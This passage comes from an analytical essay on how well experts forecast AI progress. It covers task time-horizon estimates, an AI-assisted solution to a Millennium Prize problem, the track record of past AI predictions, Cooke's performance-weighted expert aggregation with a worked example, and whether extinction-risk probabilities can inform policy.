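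Other estimates for later models vary enormously. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability that puts the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours with 80% reliability, about eight times the panel's forecast. Naam thinks such figures are badly misleading because they are 133 times what OpenAI found for its own staff's work (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times what Google found (roughly 9 minutes). The comparison is imperfect because some tasks that employees give to an AI may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Still, METR says that its own tasks are tidier than most real jobs and that AI does worse on messy ones.

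Even the 3.1-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human experts take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every task length by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 3.1 hours might be anything from 1.3 to 7.1. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

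*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows that this softness does little to help a forecaster who is too cautious. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest task AI could complete with 50% reliability would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. METR's 95% interval for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours.

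### The Millennium Prize

A forecast about mathematics is easier to check. In the summer of 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, but Buckmaster's rival work also used AI heavily, so the dispute does not affect whether the forecast came true.

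A 60% forecast for an event that happens has a fairly good Brier score of 0.16, but the score ignores when the event happened, which a timing forecast is meant to predict. If an expert had given each remaining year the same chance, the 60% would have implied only about a 7% chance of a solution by September 2026. Experts who expected progress to accelerate would have given an even lower chance.

AI Impacts asked about the same kind of milestone in 2023, giving a Millennium Prize problem as its example of a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics. The researchers' pooled answers put the 50% date more than twenty years away, around the same time as the 50% date for HLMI (2047), but the milestone was reached in less than three years.

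This could mean that HLMI is much closer than the researchers thought, or that they misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. Both are probably partly true. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check every step, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas and discard the bad ones. Nothing similar exists for wiring a house, which HLMI would also have to do. An analyst has good reason to move the 2047 date earlier, but cannot tell from the theorem how much earlier.

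### The record of older predictions

Most of these forecasts of AI's abilities turned out too cautious, although AI researchers have traditionally had a reputation for being too optimistic. The best-known study of that reputation is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). It used a collection of 257 public predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these 95 to a single year and compared it with the year the prediction was made. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed.

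If that is right, expert dates contain almost no information, and combining them adds little. Later work has weakened the case, though. AI Impacts corrected errors in the collection and divided the predictors into narrower groups. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that people working specifically on AGI gave considerably earlier dates than other AI researchers, and that people outside both AI and futurism gave later ones. Grouping all the experts together had hidden these differences, which suggest that the choice of experts matters but do not show that any group was accurate.

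Luke Muehlhauser, in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), questioned the familiar story that AI forecasts have always been too optimistic. Muehlhauser found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, that writers often exaggerate how widespread it was even then, and that few experts afterwards expected human-level AI soon.

Michie's 1972 poll supports this. Its median answer was 2022, so if AI matches people at most kinds of thinking within the next few years, as several forecasters now expect, that answer will have been less than a decade too early.

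Public predictions are also a poor sample of opinion, since people who think AI is a century away rarely announce a date. Surveys reach more of them. A constant distance of 20 years would not by itself prove a mistake. If human-level AI had a fixed 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the correct median would stay 20 years away until it arrived. But in the AI Impacts surveys, the distance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

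### Weighting people by their past accuracy

If some forecasters have better records than others, an analyst could give them more weight. Epoch AI's staff chose their weights by judgment, but Roger Cooke's "classical model", set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), calculates them. Each expert first answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or soon will. For every question, the expert gives three values: one with a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

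The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from those shares at least as much as the actual expert did. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, usually with a cutoff that gives badly calibrated experts no weight.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions, and the true answers fall in the four ranges as follows. The information scores are invented.

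| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Frank | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 2 | 1.24 | 55% |
| Gail | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 3 | 0.018 | 1% |

Frank is slightly overconfident but gives much narrower ranges than Eve, so he gets more weight. Gail's ranges are narrower still, but eight of the 20 answers fell outside them when only two should have, so she gets almost no weight. If Eve, Frank and Gail give a 20%, 40% and 90% chance of HLMI by 2035, the plain mean is 50% and the weighted mean is about 32%.

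Short-range questions about AI could serve as seed questions for this. The 2025 survey already has suitable ranges for seven such questions, though as 80% rather than 90% intervals. But seed questions on benchmarks mostly depend on the same underlying pace of progress, so 20 of them may amount to only a few independent tests. Seed questions also need to resemble the target question, and the step from test scores to HLMI is where forecasters disagree.

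The method has almost no evidence to use for long-run outcomes. Two forecasters might put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% and 0.1%, which is roughly the range between the more and less worried people in the surveys and the tournament. If each spreads the risk evenly over the years, a year without extinction shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.0014. Survival until 2100 would shift the odds by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, and extinction would leave nobody to adjust the weights.

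### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this difficulty a general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of a species building machines more capable than itself. The second is to calculate from well-tested laws, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but there is no tested theory of what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgment, which earns trust through a record of past forecasts, but forecasters cannot build such a record on extinction.

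They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to very unlikely events, and the way forecasts are scored supports this doubt. Someone who gives 1% to events that happen once in 10,000 times overstates the danger a hundredfold, yet this adds only about 0.0001 to their expected Brier score. Giving 50% to events that happen 60% of the time adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A superforecaster could therefore have earned that status while being badly wrong about every small risk. We would expect this to produce results like the tournament's eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts, who had similar short-range accuracy.

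One reply is that the objection applies to low numbers as much as to high ones. If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that the risk is unknown. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as those that also protect against more ordinary harms. This works well for modest precautions, which people who disagree about extinction can often agree to support. It helps less with a drastic measure, such as a long halt to AI development, which may be justified if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.1%.

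Another reply is to test part of the outcome forecast by looking for earlier events that bear on the danger. The institute's study of worried and sceptical forecasters tried this, but even its best questions would have closed only about one point of the gap of more than twenty points between the two groups. The 2025 survey also tried it, using OpenAI's danger ratings. These show whether a model could help someone do serious harm, which is a step in most accounts of an AI catastrophe, but they don't show whether anyone will use it that way or whether defences will work.

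Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has less force against the timing forecasts. AGI still has no reference class, but anyone can compare the forecasts with trends each year. So far, those comparisons suggest that most experts' dates have been too late. This is a reason to raise P(arrives by 2040), but it gives almost no reason to change P(goes badly, given that it arrives by 2040). Multiplying the two probabilities carries all the uncertainty in the second into the result, however good the first estimate becomes.
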